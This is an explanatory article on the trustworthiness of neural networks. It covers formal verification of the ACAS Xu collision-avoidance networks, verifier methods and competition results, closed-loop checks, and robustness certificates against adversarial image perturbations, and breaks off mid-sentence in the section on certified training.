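# Guarantees, explanations and domain knowledge in neural networks: why they are hard, and what trustworthy AI requires

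## What a neural network is and what "trustworthy" means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training program sets by working through examples. Networks now recognise objects in photographs, write text and help to forecast the weather. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, so other people can read them, test them and sometimes prove things about them. A network has no such written rules, so engineers struggle to get three things they expect of dependable software: a proof that it stays within stated limits, an explanation that matches what it computed, and behaviour consistent with what experts knew before training. Much of the technical research on "trustworthy AI" is an attempt to provide these three things.

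### Layers, weights and training

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, a review of 202 papers, describe a network as a stack of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron holds one number. The neurons of the input layer hold the data, for example the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. A neuron in any later layer takes the numbers v₁, …, vₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant called the bias:

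z = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

In the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, z then passes through a simple nonlinear function. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The ReLU function keeps a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero. A network that sorts inputs into categories has one output neuron per category, and its answer is the category whose neuron holds the largest number.

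A toy network from the survey makes this concrete. It has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and all its biases are zero. The weights leading out of the first input are 4, 0 and −1, and those out of the second are 1, −2 and 1. For the input (0, 1) the first hidden layer therefore computes the sums 1, −2 and 1, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 1. The weights leading out of these three neurons are (2, 3, −1), (−7, 6, 4) and (1, −5, 9). Because the middle neuron holds zero, its weights drop out, and the next sums are 3, −2 and 8. The same arithmetic for two further inputs gives this:

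| Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 8) |
| (1, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (8, 12, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 0, 0) | (5, 7.5, 0) |

The third input is halfway between the other two, but its result is not the halfway value, (5.5, 6, 4), because different neurons switch off for different inputs. Without ReLU, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the halfway input would always give the halfway result. ReLU lets a network fit complicated patterns, but it also means that knowing the outputs for two inputs is not enough to determine the output for an input between them.

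Training starts from random weights. The engineer supplies N examples x₁, …, x_N with their right answers y₁, …, y_N and chooses a loss function ℓ, which measures how far an answer f(x) lies from the right one. The training program then tries to lower the average:

average loss = (1/N) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(x_N), y_N)]

The training algorithm computes how the average loss would change if each weight moved a little, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Afterwards, the engineer measures the error on test examples not used in training.

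### What training on examples leaves open

A network with a low average error can still fail badly on some inputs. One that classifies 9,990 of 10,000 test photographs correctly has the same accuracy whether its ten failures are unreadable blurs or clear pictures of stop signs. Test accuracy also does not measure performance on photographs that nobody has taken. Researchers have known for more than a decade that networks have adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, and that the network gets wrong as a result. Failing to find such inputs does not prove that none exist, so Huang and colleagues do not count attack and defence techniques as certification. Ruling them out requires reasoning about every input in a region at once. That problem is NP-hard even for simple conditions on inputs and outputs, which means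 that every known exact method can, in bad cases, take time that grows extremely fast with the size of the network.

The numbers inside a network also have no agreed meaning. In a conventional program, a variable named "altitude" means altitude because a programmer put the altitude there, but nobody assigned a meaning to the 8 in the table above. The loss depends only on the outputs, so it is the same for every internal arrangement that produces the same outputs, and there are always many. For example, if we double the bias and all the weights leading into a ReLU neuron and halve all the weights leading out, the 8 becomes a 16 and every output stays the same. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes such internal representations as good at capturing statistical structure but poor at supporting inspection or intervention by a user. The numbers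 are not meaningless, and researchers often find patterns in them after training, but someone then has to interpret those patterns and show that the interpretation is right.

There is also no obvious place to put expert knowledge in a neural network, because no line of code exists where an engineer could write that a car must stop at a red light. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) divides the making of a model into four components, each of which can in principle take in prior knowledge. The training data can include the results of a physics simulation. The architecture can restrict which functions the network can represent. For example, in the early 1990s a system called KBANN derived a network's layout directly from a set of expert rules, though it could then only refine those rules and not discover new ones. The training objective can penalise violations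 of a rule. Finally, a separate component can check the finished model's outputs against a rule.

The training objective is the commonest of these routes, and its limit is visible in the formula. Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks*, give a general version with four terms. With only the terms for the task and for the outputs, it reads:

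total loss = α · (error on the task) + γ · (violation of rules about the outputs)

where α and γ are weights that the engineer tunes. Because the two terms add up, the lowest total may well include some broken rules, if breaking them buys enough accuracy elsewhere. A rule that enters this way is a soft constraint. A hard constraint holds for every output, either because the construction of the system makes a violation impossible or because something checks each output at the time of use.

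### Requirements and evidence

To check whether a system behaves properly, we need a specification, which is a statement of what the system must or must not do that is precise enough to check it against. "Drive carefully" is too vague, but "whenever the car ahead is nearer than ten metres, the commanded acceleration is not positive" is precise enough if the engineers have also defined how the car measures distance. Chiatti and colleagues mention safety specifications (the system never enters an unsafe state), performance specifications (it reaches a goal within a given time) and reliability specifications (from given starting conditions it always reaches a target). These suit controllers better than, for example, a program that summarises medical records, for which nobody has a complete specification.

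A guarantee is a claim about behaviour that holds, under stated assumptions, either for every input in a stated set or with a stated probability. The strongest kind is what Huang and colleagues call a Boolean guarantee, where the method either proves that the property holds or returns a counterexample. When that takes too much computation, a method may instead prove an approximation, such as an outer limit on the values an output can take. When no proof is practical, a statistical guarantee bounds the error of the claim.

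A test result is weaker than any of these because, by itself, it only records what happened on the inputs someone tried. It can support a probability bound only if we assume that the test inputs were drawn at random from the conditions in which the system will work. If 10,000 such inputs all pass, the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The bound no longer applies if those conditions change, and even when it holds, one particular input could fail every time.

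An explanation is an account of why a system produced an output. Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning they come from a separate method applied after training. An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the output. An explanation can be readable without being faithful. For example, a short, sensible account of a loan refusal may persuade the applicant and the bank even though the network relied on something else.

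Domain knowledge is what experts know before they see any training data. von Rueden and colleagues define knowledge as validated information about relations between entities, and they identify eight forms of it: algebraic equations, logic rules, simulation results, differential equations, knowledge graphs (networks of facts such as "man wears shirt"), probabilistic relations, invariances and human feedback. An invariance is a change that should make no difference, such as rotating a picture of a triangle. They observe that the more formally knowledge is written down, the easier it is to build into a learning system. Newton's second law is therefore easier to use than a physician's sense that a patient looks unwell, even if that sense is reliable.

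A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules, such as logic, programs or solvers. Chiatti and colleagues define the symbolic part broadly, as any computer program. Their definition therefore includes a language model that writes and runs Python code, as well as AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google DeepMind that pairs neural networks with a search through legal moves. They observe that many leading AI systems are already neurosymbolic, but this follows in part from their broad definition, so it is weaker evidence for any particular way of combining neural networks with symbolic programs.

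### Four accounts of trustworthy AI

The oldest relevant account of trustworthiness comes from engineering practice. In their survey, Huang and colleagues reduce it to a formula, "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation", and take both terms from the car and aircraft industries. For certification, a manufacturer has to show an authority that a product meets a set of high-level requirements before it goes on sale. For explanation, users have a manual describing what to expect during the product's life, and investigators can find out why something unexpected happened and write a report. Huang and colleagues propose that networks go through the same two processes. The formula has no separate term for domain knowledge, which would come in only if a requirement happened to express it.

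Public policy soon gave the word a much wider sense. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which a High-Level Expert Group wrote and revised after more than 500 public comments, ask that AI be lawful, ethical and robust. They turn this into seven requirements:

- human control: people can make informed decisions and oversee the system
- robustness and safety, including a fallback plan for failures
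- privacy, together with sound management of the data
- transparency, which covers traceable decisions and explanations suited to the person concerned
- fairness, which means avoiding unfair bias and giving people with disabilities access
- benefit to society and the environment, with future generations in view
- accountability, through audits and a way to obtain redress

Guarantees relate mainly to robustness and safety, and explanations mainly to transparency. Most of the remaining requirements concern the people and organisations around a system at least as much as the system itself. The group followed up in July 2020 with a checklist that developers and deployers fill in themselves.

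TAILOR, a European research network on the foundations of trustworthy AI, turned the policy goal into a technical programme. According to *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*, a project page from CRIL, a member laboratory, the network had 55 academic and industrial partners and ran from 2020 to 2024. Its plan listed six dimensions: explainability, safety, fairness, accountability (with reproducibility), privacy, and sustainability. Its later handbook followed the expert group's seven headings, with some acknowledged differences in emphasis, such as more attention to post-hoc explanations than to transparency.

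TAILOR stood out for its claim that trustworthy AI is not possible without an integrated approach to learning, reasoning and optimisation. The plan bases this claim on the weaknesses of learning from data and building from knowledge when each is used alone. Systems that learn only from data sometimes need more data than is available, and they yield opaque models that explain little and reason poorly. Systems built only from knowledge are easier to understand, but the knowledge is hard to write down and even harder to acquire. These weaknesses are good reasons to try combining the two, but they do not show that no other approach could work. The plan was written before the research and offers no experimental evidence for that stronger claim.

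Chiatti and colleagues, seventeen researchers whose paper of August 2026 grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, share TAILOR's preference for combination but present it as a set of design choices. They place a system on four scales:

- *Reasoning* runs from the implicit pattern-matching of a network to formal inference.
- *Assurances* runs from networks that their makers trained without any requirements, through soft and hard constraints, to networks that satisfy a requirement by design.
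- *Interfacing* concerns the channel between system and user, in both directions: explanations come out, and domain knowledge goes in.
- *Learning* runs from systems that do not learn at all, through learning from data alone, to learning under the guidance of knowledge and to systems that revise the knowledge itself.

The scales are useful because a system can be high on one and low on another. AlphaGo cannot make an illegal move, since its search considers only moves that the rules of Go allow, and an engineer can give it new rules. Yet nobody can tell from the system why a particular move is promising. So a system can provide strong assurance without any explanation, and the ease of adding knowledge to it doesn't imply that it can give reasons for its decisions. The paper treats the scales only qualitatively, so they don't measure how far apart two systems are, and it states that practical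 use will need formal definitions and metrics.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Philosophers have objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, an attitude that one person takes towards another, from trustworthiness, a property of the person trusted. Either can exist without the other, since people trust swindlers and doubt honest strangers. Most philosophers also hold that trust is more than reliance. The philosopher Annette Baier argued that someone who trusted and was let down can feel betrayed, while someone who merely relied, as an owner relies on an alarm clock, can only be disappointed.

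On that view, a network is like the clock. *In AI We Trust*, an essay on AI ethics, argues that AI has no goodwill towards anyone and cannot answer for what it does, so the field should speak of "reliable AI" and ask for trustworthiness from the organisations that build and use it. *Beyond the algorithm* describes an alternative by Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. On their account, an artificial system can have obligations of a kind, which come from the function its designers gave it and the function it has acquired through a history of successful performance. Goodwill strengthens trustworthiness but is not necessary for it.

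The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that the more someone monitors and constrains another person, the less she is trusting that person, and that if she had a guarantee she would not need to trust at all. By this reasoning, a proof about a network, or a filter that blocks its unsafe actions, makes trust in the philosophers' sense less necessary but does not earn it. That seems the right way to see most of the methods engineers use, though the methods don't depend on whether we call the result trust.

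*The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, finds no widespread agreement on what "trustworthy AI" means. It attributes the confusion to four worldviews, which treat trust as a matter of measurement, social relations, power or everyday checking. Kara, writing for the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, reports the complaint that the word has become a "conceptual sponge".

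From here on, "trustworthy" has a narrow meaning that belongs to the measuring worldview. A system is trustworthy if it merits trust, whether or not anybody actually trusts it, and the case for this consists of checkable evidence that the system meets stated requirements. This is close to what Huang and colleagues mean by certification and explanation, and to what the RAIL paper calls assurances and interfacing. It leaves out much of what the European expert group asked for, above all privacy, fairness and sustainability. A network could therefore meet every requirement its engineers wrote down and still be one that nobody should deploy. Judging it on privacy, fairness and sustainability takes other kinds of evidence, about how an organisation collects data, how errors fall on different groups of people and how much energy the computing uses.

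## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of small networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible midair collision. Engineers have been developing a newer system, ACAS X, which has a version for unmanned aircraft called ACAS Xu. When another aircraft comes near, ACAS Xu advises whether to turn, which way and how sharply. Its developers first stored this advice in a table indexed by sensor readings. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified aircraft electronics, so they also trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

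The networks use less memory than the tables but are harder to check. Engineers can go through a table entry by entry, whereas a network produces advice for every reading, including the infinitely many between its training examples. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot cover them all. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) therefore tried to prove properties of an early prototype of the networks. Researchers still use these prototype networks to compare verifiers, programs that try either to prove that a network meets a specification or to find an input that breaks it.

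### Forty-five networks and ten properties

Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs, which describe the aircraft that carries the system and the other one, the "intruder":

- ρ, the distance between them, in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, as an angle from the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds, in feet per second

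Two further quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network the system uses. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the developers chose nine values between 0 and 100 seconds for the time, which gives 5 × 9 = 45 networks. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

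Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 is that if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". As a formula:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores

An angle of 3.14 radians is half a turn, so ψ ≥ 3.10 means that the two aircraft are flying in nearly opposite directions.

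Engineers could write this down because there are only five inputs, each has a physical meaning and a known range, and aviation experts have firm views about what should happen in a head-on encounter. They also had the original table to compare with. Image classifiers lack these advantages. One well-known classifier takes 150,528 numbers as input, and nobody can write inequalities that specify which combinations show a pedestrian.

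| Property | Situation and required advice | Networks checked | Outcome in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 unfinished |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
| 3 | Intruder close, ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs |
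| 4 | Intruder close, ahead and flying away, but more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proof |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | unfinished |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | counterexample |
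| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proof |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof |

The verifier's counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already hinted at this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The counterexamples to property 2 instead revealed a fault in the requirement, which went unnoticed until the proof failed. Nearly every network violated the property, and the developers decided that this was acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may be advised to keep turning even when the intruder is far off.

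The ten properties are also far from a complete specification. Six of them each apply to a single network, and property 3 covers 300 feet of a distance range that extends to about 60,000 feet.

### A proof for two neurons

A network with two neurons is enough to show how a verifier works. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 2.5. For that we need an upper limit on y that holds for all inputs.

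The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value each quantity can take. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent. The sum neuron reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and the difference neuron only when x₂ = −1, so they cannot both reach 2 at once.

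Linear bounds preserve some of that connection. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), which means that ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. If we put this in place of both ReLUs, we get

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

Now x₂ cancels out and the limit falls from 4 to 3. This is still not enough.

The exact method is to split the problem into cases. A ReLU neuron is called active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once we fix which neurons are active, no ReLU remains and y is an ordinary linear expression:

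| Sum neuron | Difference neuron | y equals | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

The four cases cover every input, so the maximum is 2 and the property holds.

All three methods are sound, meaning they never prove a false property. Interval and linear bounds are incomplete because they can fail to prove a true property, as they did here. A reported limit of 3 therefore doesn't show that anything is wrong with the network. Case splitting is both sound and complete, but it can take far too long.

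### Why exact proof is hard

Every additional neuron can double the number of cases, so two neurons give up to 4 cases, ten give up to 1,024, and the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these cases can never occur, but a verifier has to determine which ones.

Katz and colleagues gave a strong reason to doubt that any method can avoid this growth for all networks. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, for which researchers have found none in decades of trying. Here, checking a proposed input only requires running it through the network and seeing whether the conditions hold.

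The harder half of the proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", where each letter is either true or false. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause at once. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, "not c" is 1 − c, and a single ReLU neuron is enough to evaluate the clause:

clause value = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

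If a and b are false and c is true, ReLU receives 1 and the clause value is 0. For every other choice, ReLU receives zero or a negative number, so the clause value is 1, however many parts of the clause are true. The network adds up the values of all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if some choice satisfies every clause. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

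A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. The expression that Katz and colleagues print to exclude such values fails to do so, because 0.5 also passes. We can instead use ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. If the network adds up this expression for all its inputs and we require the total to be at most zero, every input must be 0 or 1.

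NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out verifying a particular network of a particular size. Practical work since 2017 has largely focused on ways to avoid checking most of the cases.

### Bound first, split only where necessary

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, postpones splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. Each neuron gets two variables, one for its value before ReLU and one for its value after, and these may temporarily violate the ReLU relation. The program repairs the violations one at a time and splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Meanwhile it tightens the limits on every variable, which often shows that a neuron can only be active, or only inactive, for the inputs in question. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of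 the neurons left none undecided.

Most of the strongest verifiers today start from bounds instead. The best known is α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois. According to the team's description in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it combines bound propagation with a search method called branch and bound. Bound propagation applies linear bounds such as z/2 + 1 through all the layers, until the output lies between two linear functions of the inputs. It is easy to find the largest value of a linear function over a box of inputs, because each input goes to one end of its range. Graphics processors do this arithmetic very fast, and for many subproblems at once.

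Branch and bound then works like this:

1. Compute a bound for the whole input region. If it is good enough, the proof is complete.
2. If not, pick a neuron that could still be either active or inactive and split the problem into those two branches.
3. Compute a new bound for each branch, where the chosen neuron no longer needs an approximation.
4. Drop every branch whose bound is good enough and split the others again. Stop early if an actual input turns up that breaks the property.

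In the two-neuron example, the bound for the whole region is 3, so we split on the sum neuron. If it is inactive, then y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, and that branch is finished even though the difference neuron is still undecided. If it is active, the bound is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which can still reach 3, so this branch needs another split. That leaves three final cases instead of four. The saving is trivial here, but in a large network, finishing a branch with 200 neurons undecided removes up to 2²⁰⁰ cases.

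The α in the tool's name refers to slopes that the program adjusts. The end points fix the upper line for a ReLU, but the lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1, since ReLU(z) ≥ αz for all of them. Lower lines matter when a later layer subtracts a neuron's value. If the example were ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), then α = 1 would give an upper limit of 3 and α = 0 would give 2, which is the true maximum. The program searches for good slopes much as training searches for good weights. The β part adds the conditions that define a branch, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, to the calculation of the bound.

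When a network has few inputs, a verifier can also split the input region into smaller pieces. Dividing the range of x₂ into four equal strips gives each ReLU a narrower range of inputs, so its upper line fits more closely. The linear bounds are then 2.4 for the two outer strips and 2.3 for the two inner ones. All are below 2.5, which proves the property without deciding whether any neuron is active. This method suits ACAS Xu because halving all five input ranges produces only 32 boxes. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 input values, halving every range would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

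### From days to two minutes

The 2017 experiments were slow. Property 4 took about five minutes per network on average, but property 9 took 28 hours for one network, and property 6 took 50 hours. Of the 171 checks, 166 finished, and together they took about ten days of computing. Reluplex still clearly outperformed the general-purpose solvers of the time. On eight much simpler problems involving two of the networks, with a four-hour limit for each problem, the best of five such solvers solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

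VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers, still includes ACAS Xu. The competition tests the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 instances. In 2026 each instance had a time limit of 116 seconds, so that the whole set would fit into six hours. Three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 instances and finding a counterexample in 47. The solved instances included the check of property 7 that Reluplex never finished.

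Part of this speed-up comes from hardware, since the three tools ran on a cloud machine with a graphics processor. Reluplex was also a proof of concept, the networks have been public for nine years, and teams choose their own settings for each benchmark. But hardware and tuning are unlikely to explain the whole speed-up. Ladner and colleagues include a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then propagates bounds without any splitting. It solved 92 of the 186 instances. So about half of the ACAS Xu instances are now easy, but much of the rest still requires a good branching method to solve in time.

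The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total. The results were as follows:

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved (of 3,373) | ACAS Xu instances solved (of 186) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 186 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 186 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 186 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 183 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 177 |
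| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 184 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 179 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 118 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 92 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 178 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 183 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 157 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 85 |

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, and the best tool on each benchmark then gets 100. The highest possible total is therefore 2,400. Because every benchmark counts equally, a tool that enters many benchmarks can overtake one that solves more instances. Bright, for example, entered 11 benchmarks and NNV entered 19. SobolBox's count of solved instances also needs care, because the tool samples inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its author calls such results "high-confidence but unsound", so they are not proofs in the sense used here.

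α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools. The newcomer in second place is more surprising. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, and they describe the tool as "vibe-coded", meaning that the AI wrote the program from their instructions. Its result suggests that the known techniques are by now well enough understood for an AI system to reimplement and combine them. It also makes it more pressing to ask who checks the verifier, since several of the tools in the competition gave wrong answers.

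One benchmark in the competition tests the worst case with 100 3-SAT logic puzzles of up to 100 variables, encoded in ReLU networks much as described above. Four tools decided all 100 correctly. Size is a more serious obstacle. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 160 of 200 instances on two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million. The tool's developers had proposed this benchmark and had left out the images that basic bound propagation could already handle. Those instances also concern a much more modest kind of property, that tiny changes to one photograph leave the answer the same.

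### From the network to the aircraft

A proof of property 3 does not establish that the aircraft will avoid a head-on collision. The property covers only aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn begun then would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. Safety depends on the advice given in the preceding half minute or so, which property 3 does not cover. A similar property for greater distances would not be enough either, because a network could satisfy it by switching between "strong left" and "strong right" every second, which would keep the aircraft on roughly its original course.

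Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice avoids collisions. They suggested combining their method with earlier work on the table version, in which researchers looked for situations where no collision can occur.

To answer that question, a verifier has to follow the whole loop. The network gives advice, the aircraft changes course, and the new positions and speeds become the network's next inputs. Proving properties of this loop is called closed-loop verification, while everything in the tables above is open-loop. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition for closed-loop tools, which does not rank them. In 2026 it had four participants and 12 benchmarks. By comparison, VNN-COMP had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks across its two tracks.

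In these benchmarks a differential equation describes the physical system:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

where x is the state (positions, speeds and so on) and u is the output of the network. The verifier starts from a whole set of possible states. It bounds the network's output over that set, computes a larger set that is certain to contain every state the system can reach before the network's next decision, and starts again from there. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for the period covered.

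Every step adds some slack, which carries over to the next. In one benchmark, a cruise control system has to keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front slows down. Its network makes a decision every tenth of a second, so the verifier has to go through the loop 50 times. If each round made the set 10% too wide, it would end up more than 100 times too wide. Bounds that are adequate for one pass through a network can therefore be useless in a loop. CROWN-Reach, an extension of α,β-CROWN, tries to limit the slack by describing the physical motion with polynomials and tracking how they depend on the starting state. If the result is still too loose, it splits the set of starting states and treats the parts separately.

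One of the 12 benchmarks, VerticalCAS, is closely related to ACAS Xu and advises pilots on climbing and descending. It uses nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each has three inputs and 100 ReLU neurons. The networks issue advice every second to avoid a near midair collision, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The model also has to include the pilot, who after "clear of conflict", for example, may accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or do neither. Ten seconds of that advice allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of choices, and a proof has to cover all of them.

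Even then, the guarantee depends on how the model describes the other aircraft. In VerticalCAS, the intruder flies horizontally along a fixed course, and the aircraft receiving the advice keeps a constant horizontal speed. These assumptions reduce the encounter to three numbers that a verifier can handle. A proof would apply to an intruder that holds its course, but not to one that starts to climb or follows advice from its own collision avoidance system.

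## Image classifiers: what robustness certificates and statistical guarantees cover

Engineers could write down what an ACAS Xu network should advise when two aircraft meet head-on, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. There would be little need to train a network to recognize pedestrians if such a specification existed.

Researchers therefore try to prove a substitute property called local robustness. They take a photograph whose label they know and try to show that the network gives the same label to every image that differs from it only slightly. Such a proof is called a robustness certificate.

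### Every image within ε

Interest in local robustness comes from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that networks get wrong. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) shows a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after one pixel is changed to green. More often, the alteration is spread over the whole image, and it works because many small effects can add up. Suppose a network decides between "cat" and "dog" using one weighted sum of the 3,072 input values in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, with every weight either 0.05 or −0.05. We change each value by 2/255 on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), which is less than 1% of the range. Raising the values with positive weights and lowering the others moves the sum by 3,072 × 0.05 × 2/255, or about 1.2. If we choose each direction at random, the changes nearly cancel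 and typically move the sum by about 0.02. An attacker can therefore change the network's answer on an image where "cat" leads by 1, but random noise of the same size almost certainly won't.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition of local robustness covers any such attacker. For a photograph x with the correct label y and a limit ε on the change to each value, it reads:

for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, the highest-scoring class is y

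Any x′ that breaks this condition is an adversarial example. Each value in a stored image has 256 possible brightness levels, so at ε = 2/255 each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph can take up to five levels. This allows up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, different images. Verifiers check them all at once using bound propagation and splitting, as they do for ACAS Xu.

Searching for adversarial examples takes much less computation. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts from a random image in the region, repeatedly moves every pixel value in the direction that lowers the score of the right label, and pulls back any value that leaves the region. It often finds an adversarial example, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. One of the VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list contains counterexamples designed to be hard for this kind of search to find.

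A certificate covers one photograph and one type of change, a small change to each pixel value. The next frame from a moving camera will usually differ from that photograph by more than ε and would need its own certificate. The certificate doesn't cover the green pixel on the traffic light, because that pixel changed a lot. It also doesn't cover rain, shadows or a shift of the whole picture by one pixel, since such a shift can completely change the values along sharp edges.

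Researchers can also verify robustness to other changes if a few numbers describe them. In one of the competition's benchmarks, the camera moves through a room, but only within ranges such as a hundredth of a millimetre of travel or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. Another benchmark uses a second network to draw slanted versions of handwritten digits, so a proof covers only the slants that network can produce.

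The definition also needs the correct label, y. People have supplied labels for the images in a test set, but not for those a network encounters on the road. There, a verifier can prove at most that the network's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. A network that labels every image "empty road" is perfectly robust in this sense. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round, so exact and rounded calculations can classify images differently when they lie extremely close to the boundary between two labels.

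### Training networks for certification

Few photographs get a certificate if the network had ordinary training, because most of them have adversarial examples nearby. In adversarial training, the engineer runs an attack throughout training and has the network learn from the altered images. That makes the network more robust, though the verifier's bounds may still be too loose to prove it. Certified training puts the bounds themselves into the loss. The competition's hardest image classifiers come from a method of this type called MTL-IBP, which mixes two terms:

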